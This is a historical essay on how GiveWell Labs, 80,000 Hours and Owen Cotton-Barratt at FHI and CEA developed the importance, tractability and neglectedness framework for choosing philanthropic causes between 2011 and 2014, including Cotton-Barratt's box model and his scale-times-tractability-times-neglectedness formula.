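# How the importance, tractability, neglectedness framework began: GiveWell Labs, FHI and CEA

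## Choosing a cause becomes a research question, 2011 to 2012

The importance, tractability, neglectedness framework is a way to decide which of the world's problems should get the next dollar or hour of effort. It ranks causes by how much good would come of progress (importance), how easily extra effort produces progress (tractability), and how little money and effort they already receive (neglectedness).

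A cause here means a set of problems or opportunities, such as malaria control or criminal justice reform, where the people working on them tend to interact and need overlapping knowledge. Researchers at a few linked organisations in the United States and Oxford developed the framework between about 2012 and 2014. *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025), a public account of how the large American funder Coefficient Giving picks its causes, still uses the same three criteria.

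Neglectedness is the least intuitive of the three criteria, because it counts against a cause that many people already think is urgent and pay for. The reason is marginal value, the good that the next dollar or hour does, as opposed to the average good done by all those already spent. *EA Concept*, an introductory page on the idea, explains it with the economists' old puzzle of water and diamonds. Water keeps everyone alive, so on average it is worth far more than diamonds. But people in rich countries have plenty of water, so one more gallon is worth very little to them, while one more diamond still fetches a high price.

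According to the EA Forum's *Thinking at the margin*, resources usually have diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit achieves less than the one before. In philanthropy, this happens because the first competent funder in a field pays for the best projects, and the next chooses from what is left. Coefficient Giving gives an example from medical research. Cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis but receives about 100 times the research money, over $80 billion a year against $800 million. That is about twelve times as much per death. If returns diminish in much the same way in both fields, the next million dollars achieves more against tuberculosis. That assumption is uncertain, because budgets and death counts don't show whether tuberculosis researchers have good projects waiting for money.

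### The organisations

GiveWell is an American nonprofit that looks for the charities where donations do the most good. In *An essential question that no one is asking charities* (2009), it argued that a proven and cost-effective programme is not reason enough to give. Donors also need to know whether more money will lead to more of the programme, which GiveWell called "room for more funding".

In September 2011 GiveWell opened a second line of research, GiveWell Labs. Co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Announcing GiveWell Labs* (2011) that it would consider any giving opportunity in any sector, with about a quarter of GiveWell's research time and at least $1 million that donors had promised. Its close partner was Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Tuna and Moskovitz had met GiveWell in 2011 and aimed to give away most of their wealth within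 their lifetimes, Karnofsky wrote in *GiveWell and Good Ventures* (2012). GiveWell and Good Ventures each kept their own board and full authority over their own funds, according to Good Ventures' *Teaming Up With GiveWell*.

Accounts differ on how much Good Ventures had to do with the change of direction. Coefficient Giving's *Our History* traces GiveWell Labs to that first meeting. In a memo for its board, GiveWell (2012) wrote that staff had been considering project funding as early as February 2011, and that the reasons for a change had been building up independently of Good Ventures. The memo is much closer to the events, but the prospect of very large donors was there from the start. When Karnofsky explained the launch in *Why GiveWell Labs?* (2011), he said its two goals were to find better giving opportunities and to be able to advise donors of seven-figure sums.

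GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, separated from GiveWell in 2017, shortened its name to Open Philanthropy in 2019 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

The Oxford side of the work came from two organizations. One was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future, and which closed in April 2024. The other was the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). According to CEA's *Our history*, it began in 2011 as an umbrella body for Giving What We Can, a community of donors dating from 2009, and 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. CEA's founders chose the name "effective altruism" for their movement, whose members use explicit reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money or time. In 2014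 CEA and FHI formed the Global Priorities Project, which ran until 2016. Its lead researcher, Owen Cotton-Barratt, put the three factors into a formula in 2014.

These groups were in contact early on. MacAskill recalls in *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* (2014) that Nick Beckstead was one of the 17 people who voted on CEA's name in November 2011. Six months later, GiveWell was advising Beckstead and some Giving What We Can volunteers who were gathering information on organisations that work on global catastrophic risks, according to Karnofsky's *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes* (2012).

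The whole field was tiny. The researcher Katja Grace surveyed it in 2014, with Beckstead's help, and 80,000 Hours published her summary. Grace, in *Cause prioritization research*, found three nonprofits that probably made up most of those whose main work was to look for the best causes:

- GiveWell Labs, at about $1.2 million a year. Grace got this figure by taking GiveWell Labs to be very roughly half of GiveWell, which had a budget of $2.5 million.
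- The Copenhagen Consensus Center, at $1 million to $2 million. It commissions leading economists to rank interventions across many causes, and it addresses governments more than donors.
- The Global Priorities Project, with one researcher. Cotton-Barratt himself reckoned its staff at perhaps one and a half full-time people, counting small amounts of several colleagues' time, according to Grace (2014), in *Conversation with Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Global Priorities Project*.

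That makes about $3 million. Americans gave $316 billion to charity in 2012, so these groups spent roughly $1 on comparing causes for every $100,000 Americans gave. FHI was spending another £700,000, but Grace counted it as a supplier of relevant research, not as a group that ranked causes. Foundations may also have done such work in private, and Grace put the total for deliberate cause prioritisation at probably under $10 million. She cautioned that many of the eight people she interviewed belonged to the effective altruism movement, as she did, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked.

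### From projects to causes

GiveWell took up the question of how to choose a cause after its search for charities proved disappointing. From 2007 to 2011 it had looked for existing charities with proven, cost-effective programmes, and by 2012 it thought it had found nearly all of them. Karnofsky (2012) wrote in *Some History Behind Our Shifting Approach to Research* that GiveWell's staff had expected charities to have their own plans and seek funders for them, as companies seek investors, but charities kept asking what GiveWell wanted to fund. He concluded that funders often set the agenda, and that a funder who sets a poor one suffers no consequences except those it imposes on itself. A foundation that picks the wrong problem therefore faces no outside correction comparable to the loss of customers that a company with a bad plan suffers.

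In *Why GiveWell Labs?* he had already suggested that the choice of sector could be the "dominant determinant" of how much good a donor does. He also wrote that medical research aimed at poor countries may have been an excellent choice before the Gates Foundation arrived, but he guessed that the opportunities had since shrunk drastically because the foundation had tried to fund the best ones. He was applying the idea of diminishing returns to a whole sector, about eight months before GiveWell had any list of what makes a good cause.

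The first criteria GiveWell Labs published were for choosing giving opportunities, which could be single projects, rather than causes. Karnofsky (2011), in *GiveWell Labs*, listed five. The first was upside, the potential to go extremely well. The second was a high likelihood of doing a respectable amount of good per dollar, and he admitted that these two would often conflict. The third was accountability, so that GiveWell could recognise a failure and learn from it in public, and the fourth was people it had confidence in. The last was room for more funding, meaning that GiveWell preferred projects that would not happen without its money.

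Karnofsky gave no formula for weighing these five criteria. He wanted an opportunity to be strong on at least one of upside and likelihood of success, on at least one of accountability and people, and on room for more funding. He also rejected estimating the expected good of every project and ranking by the result, because he did not think this would produce the most good in practice.

By February 2012 GiveWell Labs was the organisation's first priority for the year, Karnofsky wrote in *GiveWell's Plan for 2012* (2012). On 2 May he turned from projects to causes in a GiveWell blog post, "Strategic Cause Selection". He wrote that most major foundations first choose broad areas such as US education or the environment, then talk to people in the field and draw up a strategy, and finally find and evaluate grantees. He thought the last two steps made sense, but that foundations chose their areas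 almost entirely "from the heart", with no systematic review. He guessed that this choice accounted for most of the variation in how much good philanthropists do.

Karnofsky cited a conversation with Paul Brest of the Hewlett Foundation to support his description of foundations, and Grace later heard much the same from the philanthropic advisers she interviewed. Karnofsky offered no data for his claim that causes differ more than grantees within a cause do, which he called a working hypothesis. The claim is plausible, but nobody at GiveWell had measured whether it was true.

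### Four qualities of a good cause

The post of 2 May listed four qualities, which Karnofsky expected to revise a good deal.

Karnofsky thought a good cause should have a large gap between the world as it is and as it could and should be. His example was global health and nutrition. Most people in countries such as the United States have enough to eat and can get cheap, effective medical care, which shows that such a world is possible, but much of the planet is far from it. Other causes aim for a world that may or may not be achievable, such as one in which nobody dies of cancer. Karnofsky described the size of the gap as a measure of how big or ambitious a cause is, and it is an early form of importance.

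The cause should also lack "constituents" who can bring about the change without philanthropy. Businesses will serve people who can pay for help, and governments will serve people who can put pressure on politicians. That leaves philanthropy to help people who have little money or power, and to fund public goods that benefit everyone, but slowly, such as basic research.

The other two qualities are a shortage of other strong philanthropic funders and good results from the strong funders already there. Karnofsky suggested that good results could partly offset the concern that a cause already has strong funders. He had heard of a philanthropist who avoided global health because the Gates Foundation was probably already funding the best opportunities. Karnofsky thought this reasoning was partly valid, but that when funders in a field keep finding excellent projects, there is some reason to believe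 more remain.

Two of the four qualities, a shortage of funders and good performance by existing funders, pull against each other. The presence of Gates counts against global health on the first of these and in its favour on the other, and Karnofsky gave no rule for weighing one against the other. A donor needs to know whether existing funders leave good projects unfunded, and neither quality measures that. A cause that no one funds does as well as possible on the shortage of funders but can't be scored on their performance, which was the only one of the four qualities that bore directly on whether money spent in a field achieves anything.

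### Eighty-two foundations, four priorities

To judge which areas had few funders, GiveWell had to find out what funders already supported. Karnofsky (2012) published the results on 8 May in *What Large-Scale Philanthropy Focuses On Today*. The GiveWell volunteer Victoria Dimond and Good Ventures had gone through the websites of the top 100 independent foundations in the United States and recorded every programme area from the 82 that were informative enough to use. GiveWell also sorted a sample of about $20 billion in grants from 2009 and 2010 by subject.

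Of the 82 foundations, 46 worked on US schools and preschools, 42 on US poverty and 30 on arts and culture. Fourteen worked on climate change or energy, two on nuclear non-proliferation and one on biological threats. Global catastrophic risks other than climate change received 0.1% of the money in the sample, or roughly $20 million.

The count is a limited measure of neglect. It covers only private American foundations, so it leaves out governments, which pay for most work on some of these problems. It also counts foundations rather than dollars, and the two measures can differ. Climate and energy appeared on 14 lists but drew only about 1% of the money. Karnofsky also acknowledged that GiveWell had lumped together the kinds of work it had settled views on and split out the kinds it found interesting, which makes the interesting ones look rarer. But the count for nuclear and biological risks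 was only three foundations out of 82, so finer categories would not have changed that result very much.

The next day, 9 May, Karnofsky named the causes GiveWell Labs would look at first. He also defined strategic cause selection as listing all the causes one might work on and choosing by a combination of "potential impact" and "underinvestment by other philanthropists". He knew of no established philanthropist who did this explicitly. The four qualities from the week before had become two criteria, and neither was tractability, which would appear as a separate question in 2013.

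He chose four causes:

- Global health and nutrition, the top priority. GiveWell already knew the field and expected to find good opportunities there quickly.
- Scientific research, which accounted for many of philanthropy's best-known successes and could produce knowledge that the whole world can use. He hoped to find work that universities and governments systematically fail to fund.
- Meta-research, his term for improving the incentives of academic researchers, so that they would, for example, replicate studies and share data. Two of the 82 foundations had programmes on scholarship and open access, and he knew of none making a concerted push on the incentives themselves.
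- Global catastrophic risks, including climate change. The harm would spread so widely that no one else has good reason to pay enough to prevent it, and apart from climate change hardly any foundation was trying.

The top priority was also the cause where the Gates Foundation was strongest. For this cause, GiveWell planned to ask major foundations which good, riskier projects they had found but could not fully fund. This plan partly resolved the conflict between the third and fourth qualities.

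The definition left out tractability, but some of the reasons for choosing between causes depended on it. Karnofsky passed over education in the United States partly because progress seemed slow even though many foundations were working on it. He worried that nobody could easily tell whether a project against catastrophic risks was succeeding. He also compared causes by "bang for the buck", which requires a guess about how much the money will achieve. Other reasons fitted neither criterion. GiveWell wanted causes it could learn from, and it set animal welfare aside because its staff were mainly interested in helping people, a reason close to personal preference. Farm animal welfare later became one of Open Philanthropy's programmes.

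GiveWell Labs spent much of its time over the following year on meta-research, Karnofsky reported in *GiveWell Labs Update* (2013), and medical meta-research came to look promising, "largely because neglected". He also reported that GiveWell Labs had begun by looking for projects but now thought it more useful to investigate causes. It planned to look briefly at many causes and closely at a few.

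## Three criteria to guide judgement: GiveWell Labs and 80,000 Hours, 2013 to 2014

On 30 May, Karnofsky (2013) explained in *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs* why GiveWell Labs had moved from projects to causes. His main reason was that a project is hard to judge without knowing the field around it. In 2012 GiveWell had considered the Cochrane Collaboration, a network that reviews medical evidence. The staff already knew Cochrane's work very well, but they had to find out who else was funding such work to get even a basic sense of Cochrane's situation. In unfamiliar fields, their opinion of a proposal could swing with each new piece of information.

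Karnofsky also thought that a funder might have to commit to a cause for several years before finding good projects. A shortage of finished proposals therefore didn't prove that a cause couldn't use more money. He cited the major foundations as an example, which is weak support because he had earlier criticised how they chose their causes.

He accepted that donors could also give well by backing proven programmes in any field, though he thought these were rare and mostly in global health, or by backing outstanding people. He thought backing people worked best for donors who found them through their own networks.

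### Three questions for every cause

GiveWell Labs planned to ask the same three questions about each cause: what is the problem, what are possible interventions, and who else is working on it? The first question gives a sense of importance, and the third gives a sense of crowdedness. The second corresponds to tractability, which the May 2012 criteria had left out. The match is loose because a list of possible interventions shows that something can be done, but not how much progress extra money would buy.

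Karnofsky expected the answers to involve judgement calls, which GiveWell would try to state openly. In *GiveWell Labs Update (September 2013)*, Karnofsky (2013) wrote that GiveWell Labs was comparing such different causes that its staff might not agree on some questions. He wanted to take intuitions into account, did not expect to formalise decisions any time soon, and would not let work on explicit frameworks delay research into causes that looked promising.

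GiveWell already distrusted formal estimates of cost-effectiveness. Its 2013 post *Flow-through effects* gives one reason. Someone who receives a bednet may go on to help other people, and an estimate of lives saved per dollar misses these indirect benefits, which could outweigh the direct ones.

### Shallow investigations

To answer the three questions for many causes, GiveWell Labs carried out shallow investigations of about 20 hours each. It planned to follow up the best causes with studies of about three months. The early shallow investigations covered migration, the detection of near-Earth asteroids, and climate change, which took much longer than 20 hours. Karnofsky reported that by early 2014 GiveWell Labs had finished 19 shallow investigations and two deeper ones. It had chosen some causes partly because its staff felt ready to study them, so the list was not a ranking of the most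 promising causes.

On the day Karnofsky's post of 30 May appeared, the staff discussed even shorter studies. GiveWell's *Research Meeting* (2013) describes a "super-shallow" study of 10 to 12 hours, with two expert conversations. Some staff feared that such a study would give a false picture of a cause, and that GiveWell would make arbitrary decisions but feel more certain of them than if it had done no research. The staff agreed that the best safeguard was to choose the right experts. This safeguard is limited, because people who know little about a field will struggle to identify the two best experts to consult, and specialists tend to believe that their own field matters.

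GiveWell's first impressions of which fields lacked funding had recently proved wrong. In 2012 its survey of foundations had suggested that almost nobody funded meta-research, but when GiveWell looked more closely, it found many such efforts and several major funders with an interest in them. Defence against biological attack had also looked neglected, but according to the Sloan Foundation, US government spending on it had risen from about $50 million in 2000 to $1.09 billion in 2010. Karnofsky concluded that there was no easy way to tell which areas lacked money, since one or two large funders could greatly change how well funded a whole field was.

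### The criteria applied to US policy

GiveWell Labs put the three criteria to work in May 2014, when it narrowed down the areas of US policy it might fund. Government budgets dwarf those of philanthropists, so it thought that money spent on changing policy could do as much good per dollar as the best direct aid. GiveWell's *Narrowing down U.S. policy areas*, published on 22 May, defines the criteria in terms of political victories:

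- Importance is how much people would benefit from a small, medium or large victory, which could mean changing a policy or stopping a harmful change.
- Tractability is the chance of winning such a victory in the short or long term.
- Crowdedness is how much of the existing advocacy already pushes for similar goals, and whether it leaves gaps that a new funder could fill.

GiveWell thought it could distinguish enormously important policy areas from reasonably important and relatively unimportant ones, but it had limited confidence even in these coarse distinctions. The criteria also overlapped. To say how much good a victory would do, the staff needed some idea of which victories were possible, which is partly a question of tractability.

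They therefore looked for causes that clearly stood out on one criterion. An enormously important cause, for example, only had to be at least as tractable and uncrowded as other enormously important causes. GiveWell chose this approach because one of the three criteria might turn out to be easier to judge reliably than the others, and nobody yet knew which. The rule avoids having to put all three on a common scale, but it can miss a cause that is good on every criterion and outstanding on none.

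The criteria were open to change. The staff had a working theory of what makes a cause promising and an overall impression of which causes were best, and they used each to correct the other. This is a reasonable way to learn in a new field, but if people adjust their criteria to fit the causes they already favour, they can no longer use those criteria to find out that they have chosen badly.

Robert Wiblin, a reader, suggested adding a measure of how confident GiveWell was that it would push policy in the right direction. Better monetary policy would be very valuable, he wrote, but experts disagree about what it is. Karnofsky replied that this confidence was important for choosing between outstanding causes but could not make a cause outstanding. Wiblin's point deserved more weight, because funding the wrong policy does harm, and the harm is greater in more important causes.

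### Criminal justice reform and labour mobility

A week later, in GiveWell's *Potential U.S. policy focus areas*, Karnofsky grouped causes by the criterion on which they stood out. Criminal justice reform stood out for tractability. Incarceration was at a historic high, crime was falling, state budgets were short of money, and some conservatives had joined the left in wanting fewer people in prison. He called this a "window of opportunity" and judged the cause at least as important as the other policy areas with such a window, and no more crowded.

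Labour mobility, which means letting more people from poor countries work in rich ones, stood out for importance. Moving can multiply a person's income several times, and some academics had estimated that enough extra migration could create value of around half of world GDP. The cause looked less promising on tractability and crowdedness. Immigration was so contentious that the obstacles to change might be extremely strong. Many groups worked on US immigration policy, but GiveWell had found no other philanthropic money for migration as a way out of poverty, so it left open how crowded the cause was.

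How crowded a cause is depends on how broadly it is defined. A doctor commenting on the post raised this point about health care, which GiveWell had set aside partly because it seemed crowded, and argued that a $2.7 trillion sector must contain neglected niches. Karnofsky agreed that GiveWell could be missing some by not dividing up such broad areas, but did not promise to look for them.

By November 2014 the staff had spoken to 100 to 200 experts on criminal justice and about 40 people on labour mobility, according to Open Philanthropy's *Writeups for Nov. 10 meeting*. They were considering spending $5 million to $30 million a year on criminal justice, although they could name seven other funders in the field. They had made three labour mobility grants totalling about $3 million, half of which went to a pilot project to help Haitians get seasonal work in the United States. A large immigration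 bill had passed the Senate in 2013 but failed in the House of Representatives, and advocates did not expect another chance before 2017.

Karnofsky (2015) reported in *Open Philanthropy Project Update* that, as of March 2015, the staff still gave substantial weight to the framework from May 2014. Their top priority was now to hire someone full-time for criminal justice, factory farming or macroeconomic policy. Labour mobility was in the next group. Karnofsky could not see enough useful work there for a full-time employee, because so few people and organisations shared GiveWell's aims. The staff had begun to rate causes on their need for a specialist as well as on the three criteria. Labour mobility shows a difficulty with using neglectedness as a guide, because a field with very few funders may also have little to fund.

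The March update came with a public spreadsheet that had a column for each criterion. The version now online is later, since it lists a criminal justice officer who had recently started, and that job was still unfilled in March. Its ratings are therefore not the ones the staff would have given in May 2014.

| | Criminal justice reform | Labour mobility |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | Moderate | Very high |
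| Tractability | Unusual window of opportunity | Appears low |
| Crowdedness | Moderate | Very low |
| Need for a full-time specialist | High | Low |
| Status | Full-time focus area | Top priority for general staff |

Labour mobility rated higher than criminal justice on two of the three criteria, but criminal justice got the full-time officer. The spreadsheet had no total score, and the staff considered whom they could hire and fund as well as the ratings.

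Tractability was also the hardest criterion to rate. Of the 24 causes on the sheet, 20 had the entry "highly uncertain", two had a window of opportunity and two appeared to have low tractability. The staff therefore had to judge most causes by importance and crowdedness alone.

### The framework of 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours had to answer a similar question for people choosing a career. On 19 December 2013 Ben Todd published 80,000 Hours' *A framework for strategically selecting a cause*, which took the names of its three factors from GiveWell Labs. Each factor came with a definition and a checklist:

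- A cause is important if progress on it would make many people better off in ways that matter. The checklist asks about large immediate benefits, help for other important causes, and a more robust and prosperous society in the long run. It also asks whether work on the cause would teach people which causes are best.
- A cause is tractable if it has definite interventions with strong evidence behind them. That evidence could be trials, a theory that experts widely accept, or a record of success in this field or a similar one.
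- A cause is uncrowded if more resources would lead to more effective interventions. The checklist asks whether society undervalues the cause for bad reasons, and whether people are leaving definite opportunities untaken.

The last item on the checklist was any existing study of costs and benefits.

This definition of tractability combines how much progress extra effort would bring with how sure anyone can be of that progress. A new field may have no trials or record of success because few people have worked on it. Such a field scores badly on tractability even if the first serious efforts would achieve a lot.

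80,000 Hours explained crowdedness with the example of malaria nets. The first nets go to the places with the most malaria, where they do the most good. Later nets go to people at lower risk, and once almost everyone has one, more money for nets achieves nothing.

It also offered a rule of thumb that, all else equal, a cause you value ten times as much as other people do should be about ten times as effective as the average cause. This follows if other people fund each cause until the last dollar to each does equal good by their values, since another dollar to your cause would then do ten times as much good by yours. But Karnofsky had found that even large foundations seldom compared causes. 80,000 Hours also warned that causes that look uncrowded from outside often prove less promising, and advised readers to ask experts about specific opportunities that no one had taken.

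### When the resource is a career

Donors with the same values can share one list of causes, because a dollar buys the same things whoever gives it. People have different skills, so the best cause for a scientist to work on may not be the best for a lawyer. A cause can also be good for donors but poor for careers, as with malaria nets. 80,000 Hours' *Which cause is most effective?*, published in January 2014, explains that nets are a good use of money because donors can pay for more nets and their delivery with little extra skilled labour. GiveWell and other groups had studied where money was short, but hardly anyone had studied where there was a shortage of skilled people.

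80,000 Hours kept personal fit out of the general ranking and brought it in afterwards. Readers could either list the most effective causes and then ask where their own skills, money and knowledge would contribute most, or score each cause for fit and look for the best overall combination. Todd thought most people gave fit too much weight, especially early in their careers, because the three factors vary enormously and often matter far more. He had no measurements of how much fit or the three factors vary, so he based this judgement on experience, including talking to about 100 people about their careers.

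### Judgement first, numbers later

80,000 Hours agreed that the aim was to do the most good in expectation, which means weighting each possible result by its probability, so that a 10% chance of ten units of good is worth the same as one unit for certain. But 80,000 Hours advised readers not to begin by calculating the expected value of the best projects in each cause.

The main problem was that there were few figures on what extra resources would achieve in different causes, so a detailed calculation could take a long time and tell the reader very little. People who build a model too early may also leave out whatever is hard to quantify, or spend too long on questions they can't answer. Even with the right factors, they may combine them wrongly, which Todd called model error. Complicated estimates are also hard for other people to check. Todd preferred to compare causes side by side and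 to rely on several partly independent pieces of evidence instead of one long calculation.

80,000 Hours suggested starting with the checklist and then estimating each factor numerically, since causes can differ so much that even rough figures show the difference. A more thorough study could end with a full model, as one input to an overall judgement. GiveWell's experience supports this limited role for numbers. It had made rough calculations of the importance of different policy areas, but wrote that they arguably added little to intuition beyond sorting causes into broad groups.

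Model error can affect a checklist too. Someone who chooses the cause with the "best overall combination" of factors must still decide how much high tractability makes up for low importance. If they do this in their head, nobody else can see or correct the weights they used.

The January article scored 11 causes from 1 to 5 on each factor, relative to the other causes on the list. 80,000 Hours said it had done this "intuitively". Promoting effective altruism and researching which causes are best came top, each with 5 for importance, 4 for tractability and 5 for uncrowdedness. Global catastrophic risks scored 4, 2 and 5, with tractability low because nobody knew which interventions would work. Global health scored 2, 5 and 3. Immigration reform got 3 for importance, although GiveWell, which used the same names for the factors, thought labour mobility might be among the most important policy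 areas of all.

80,000 Hours and its parent charity, CEA, worked on the two winning causes themselves. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that this could bias the result, but argued that they had chosen this work because they thought it was the most valuable. The article also gave alternative rankings for readers with other values or beliefs. The top two causes usually stayed near the top when one assumption changed, which 80,000 Hours took as support for its method. But causes that score high on all three factors will stay near the top if one score is lowered, even if the original scores were wrong. When several assumptions changed together, the order could change completely. Global health and biomedical research came first for a sceptical reader who trusted common sense and cared less about the distant future.

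Importance was difficult to score because it included effects on future generations. 80,000 Hours' *Yardsticks* (2014) proposed simpler measures to stand in for it. For benefits in the near future, these included years of healthy life and the logarithm of income, which reflects how an extra $100 means more to a poor person than to a rich one. For the long run, it suggested humanity's ability to cooperate and to use its powers wisely. A good yardstick, according to the article, should track real benefits and be easy to measure. 80,000 Hours trusted cooperation and wisdom more than income or health as guides to doing good, but admitted that cooperation and wisdom were difficult to measure.

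## Three factors in a formula: Owen Cotton-Barratt at FHI and CEA, 2014

GiveWell Labs and 80,000 Hours had left people to combine the three criteria by judgment. In 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt produced a formula that multiplies them. He was working on a different question at the time, which was how valuable it is to work on a problem when nobody knows how hard it is.

Cotton-Barratt had a doctorate in pure mathematics and had been an academic mathematician, according to the profile *Owen Cotton-Barratt*. In July 2014 he presented some simple models in *Prioritising under uncertainty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) at a conference at All Souls College, Oxford. By 11 December, *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) offered readers a guide to a series of articles.

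*How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, the first of the series, gives the examples of building an economical fusion reactor, settling the Goldbach conjecture and creating a machine superintelligence. Cotton-Barratt thought nobody could say how hard these were, even to within a factor of ten. Giving every child a laptop is hard too, but anyone can estimate the cost because the work repeats a known task. Without such an estimate, funders can't compare costs with benefits in the usual way. They still have to decide what to support, so they are guessing at the difficulty even if they don't notice.

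He limited the models to one-off problems, which people need to solve only once. The main examples are research problems, such as discovering a vaccine. A campaign to change a political system might also qualify.

### The box model

Cotton-Barratt assumed that every problem has a difficulty, D, measured in money or effort. Spending less than D achieves nothing, and spending D solves the problem completely. This simplifies real research, but he expected allowing for luck and differences between researchers to change the results very little.

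Nobody knows D in advance. As a rough test of this uncertainty, Cotton-Barratt suggested that no tenfold range, such as $10 million to $100 million, should have more than a 30% chance of containing D. The simplest way to describe such a problem is to choose a lower limit, x, and an upper limit, y, and give every doubling between them the same chance of containing D. On a graph with a logarithmic scale, where each doubling has the same width, the probabilities form a flat-topped box.

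Suppose that a vaccine will cost between $1 million and $10 billion to develop, and that each of the four tenfold ranges between these limits has a 25% chance of containing the true cost. Going from $1 million to $10 million costs $9 million, while going from $1 billion to $10 billion costs $9 billion, but each step adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. Returns are therefore logarithmic, meaning that every doubling of total spending within these limits adds the same amount to the chance of success.

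If researchers have already spent z without success, then D must be greater than z. Cotton-Barratt therefore cut off the part of the box below z and spread the probability evenly over what was left. The chance that one more unit of resources solves the problem is then

1 / (z ln(y/z))

where ln is the natural logarithm. After $100 million of failed work on the vaccine, the next $1 million has about a 0.22% chance of success. After $1 billion, the chance is about 0.04%. Spending has risen tenfold but the chance has fallen only fivefold, because the failures have also narrowed the range of difficulties that remain possible.

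The box is a crude approximation, but Cotton-Barratt thought that, in a typical case, it would seldom be wrong by much more than a factor of two over the middle of the range. It fails when people know more about the task than the model assumes. If part of the task is predictable and costs $1,000, spending less than that can't succeed. If a slow but certain method exists at $100,000, the chance of success jumps at that amount.

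He also considered a Pareto distribution, which follows if someone starts with no idea of the problem's scale and then learns that z was not enough. The chance of success from the next unit is then α/z, where α depends on how likely the problem is to be very difficult. Both models divide by z, so that part of the result doesn't depend on the exact shape of the distribution. He thought people would find it easier to estimate the upper limit y than α.

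### From a chance of success to three factors

In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, published in December 2014, Cotton-Barratt had to turn a chance of success into a value. He pointed out that if one group does not solve a research problem, another usually will later, so the benefit of extra work is mostly that the solution comes sooner.

He began with a funder who is the only one working on a problem and can either spend a dollar on research now or invest it and spend it a year later. Waiting earns interest, while spending now adds a small chance of having the solution this year instead of next. The value of spending now is that chance multiplied by B, the benefit of having the solution a year sooner.

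The box model gives the chance, with one correction. Some problems have no solution, so Cotton-Barratt let p stand for the probability of success by the time total spending reaches y. The chance from one more dollar becomes p / (z ln(y/z)). He wrote k for p/ln(y/z), which makes the value of the dollar

kB/z

Each part corresponds to one of the informal criteria:

- B is scale, the benefit of having the solution a year sooner.
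- 1/z is neglectedness, where z is everything spent on the problem so far.
- k = p/ln(y/z) is tractability. It rises with the probability of eventual success and falls as the problem gets harder compared with the work already done.

Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the three criteria. He thought it had always been fairly clear how to measure scale and neglectedness, but not how to put a number on tractability. The formula also shows how to trade one factor against another. Other things being equal, a problem with twice the scale of another but half the tractability is worth exactly as much.

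A lone funder should keep spending on research until kB/z falls to the interest rate. Cotton-Barratt calculated that the funder should stop after spending a total of about twice the yearly benefit, assuming 3% interest and a 50% chance of success before total spending grows a thousandfold.

The formula doesn't suit every cause. Handing out bednets scales up a programme with roughly known results per dollar, whereas a malaria vaccine could permanently solve much of the problem.

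### When other people are paying too

Few donors are alone in a field. Suppose that the world spends R a year on a problem. At that rate, an extra R would bring the solution forward by a year, so an extra dollar brings it forward by 1/R of a year and is worth B/R if a solution arrives. Cotton-Barratt added up this benefit over all the years in which the solution might come, weighting each year by its probability. To get a simple answer he assumed that:

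- the donor's money does not change what others spend before the problem is solved;
- total spending grows exponentially, by the same percentage each year;
- the benefit of a year's earlier solution, in today's money, is the same whenever the solution comes;
- the solution arrives all at once, and its difficulty follows the box model.

Faster growth in spending makes an early solution more likely, but it also means that a single dollar saves less time in later years. These two effects nearly cancel out, and the growth rate drops out of the result:

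pB / (R ln(y/z))

Neglectedness is now 1/R, which depends on annual spending, instead of 1/z, which depends on total spending to date. A field that received a lot of money decades ago but gets little today would look crowded under the lone-funder formula and neglected under this one. Past spending still counts, but only inside the logarithm, where it has less effect.

The two formulas also measure the value of different choices. The formula for a lone funder covers moving a dollar from next year to this year. The formula for a donor alongside other funders covers adding a dollar that the problem would otherwise never have received. If spending grows by 5% a year, the total to date is about 20 times the annual amount, and the formula with other funders gives a value about 20 times as high.

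The assumption about other funders is open to doubt, because a new donor might attract others to a field or persuade them that it has enough money. Cotton-Barratt thought neither would happen much in the very short term, but he had no data and said he wanted some. He also left out the money that solving a problem early would free for other uses. He thought including it would rarely change the answer by more than a factor of two.

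### What fusion research might be worth

Cotton-Barratt illustrated the formula with nuclear fusion. A quick search had turned up current spending of $1.5 billion a year, and he raised this to $5 billion to allow for talent and other things that money doesn't measure. He guessed that working fusion power would be worth $1,000 billion a year, a little over 1% of the world economy. He also supposed that there was a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reached 100 times its current level. Since ln(100) is about 4.6, the benefit of an extra dollar is

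(0.5 × $1,000 billion) / ($5 billion × 4.6) = about $22

He took this as a sign that the world might be spending far too little on fusion, and as a reason to calculate more carefully with better figures.

Cotton-Barratt thought that the model's assumptions would usually throw the result off by no more than a factor of two or three, but the inputs can be much further off. In *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems*, he invited readers to try the formula and offered his own figures for research to stop ageing. By those figures, the research looked slightly worse than the best direct health programmes. His previous estimate, for a conference talk, had been about a hundred times more favourable.

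A comment on the same post applied the formula to lobbying for open borders, the extreme form of the labour mobility that GiveWell Labs was studying. Its figures imply a return of about $25 per dollar. But the commenter was "very unsure" whether current spending was in the hundreds of millions or the tens of billions, and the return could be about ten times higher or lower depending on that figure alone.

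### Why tractability may matter less

Difficulty enters the formula only through a logarithm, so even a huge error in estimating it has a limited effect on the result. If fusion needed 10,000 times the spending to date for an even chance of success, instead of 100 times, the return would fall from $22 to $11. A hundredfold error in the annual benefit or the annual spending would change the return a hundredfold.

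Cotton-Barratt concluded that tractability may matter less than scale and neglectedness. ln(y/z) is 2.3 for a problem that needs ten times the work done so far and 13.8 for one that needs a million times, a difference of only a factor of six. He called this fortunate because difficulty is the factor that people most have to guess. It would also help GiveWell Labs, whose staff soon afterwards marked tractability "highly uncertain" for most of the causes on their list.

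He made two exceptions. A perpetual motion machine is almost certainly impossible, so p is close to zero, and so is the whole product. Sending people to other stars may be possible, but not soon, and the box model wrongly implies that the next dollar has a real chance of success. For such cases he multiplied k by a correction, θ, which can also be close to zero. In his invitation to readers, he advised using the simple formula only if a solution within the next decade or two was at least plausible.

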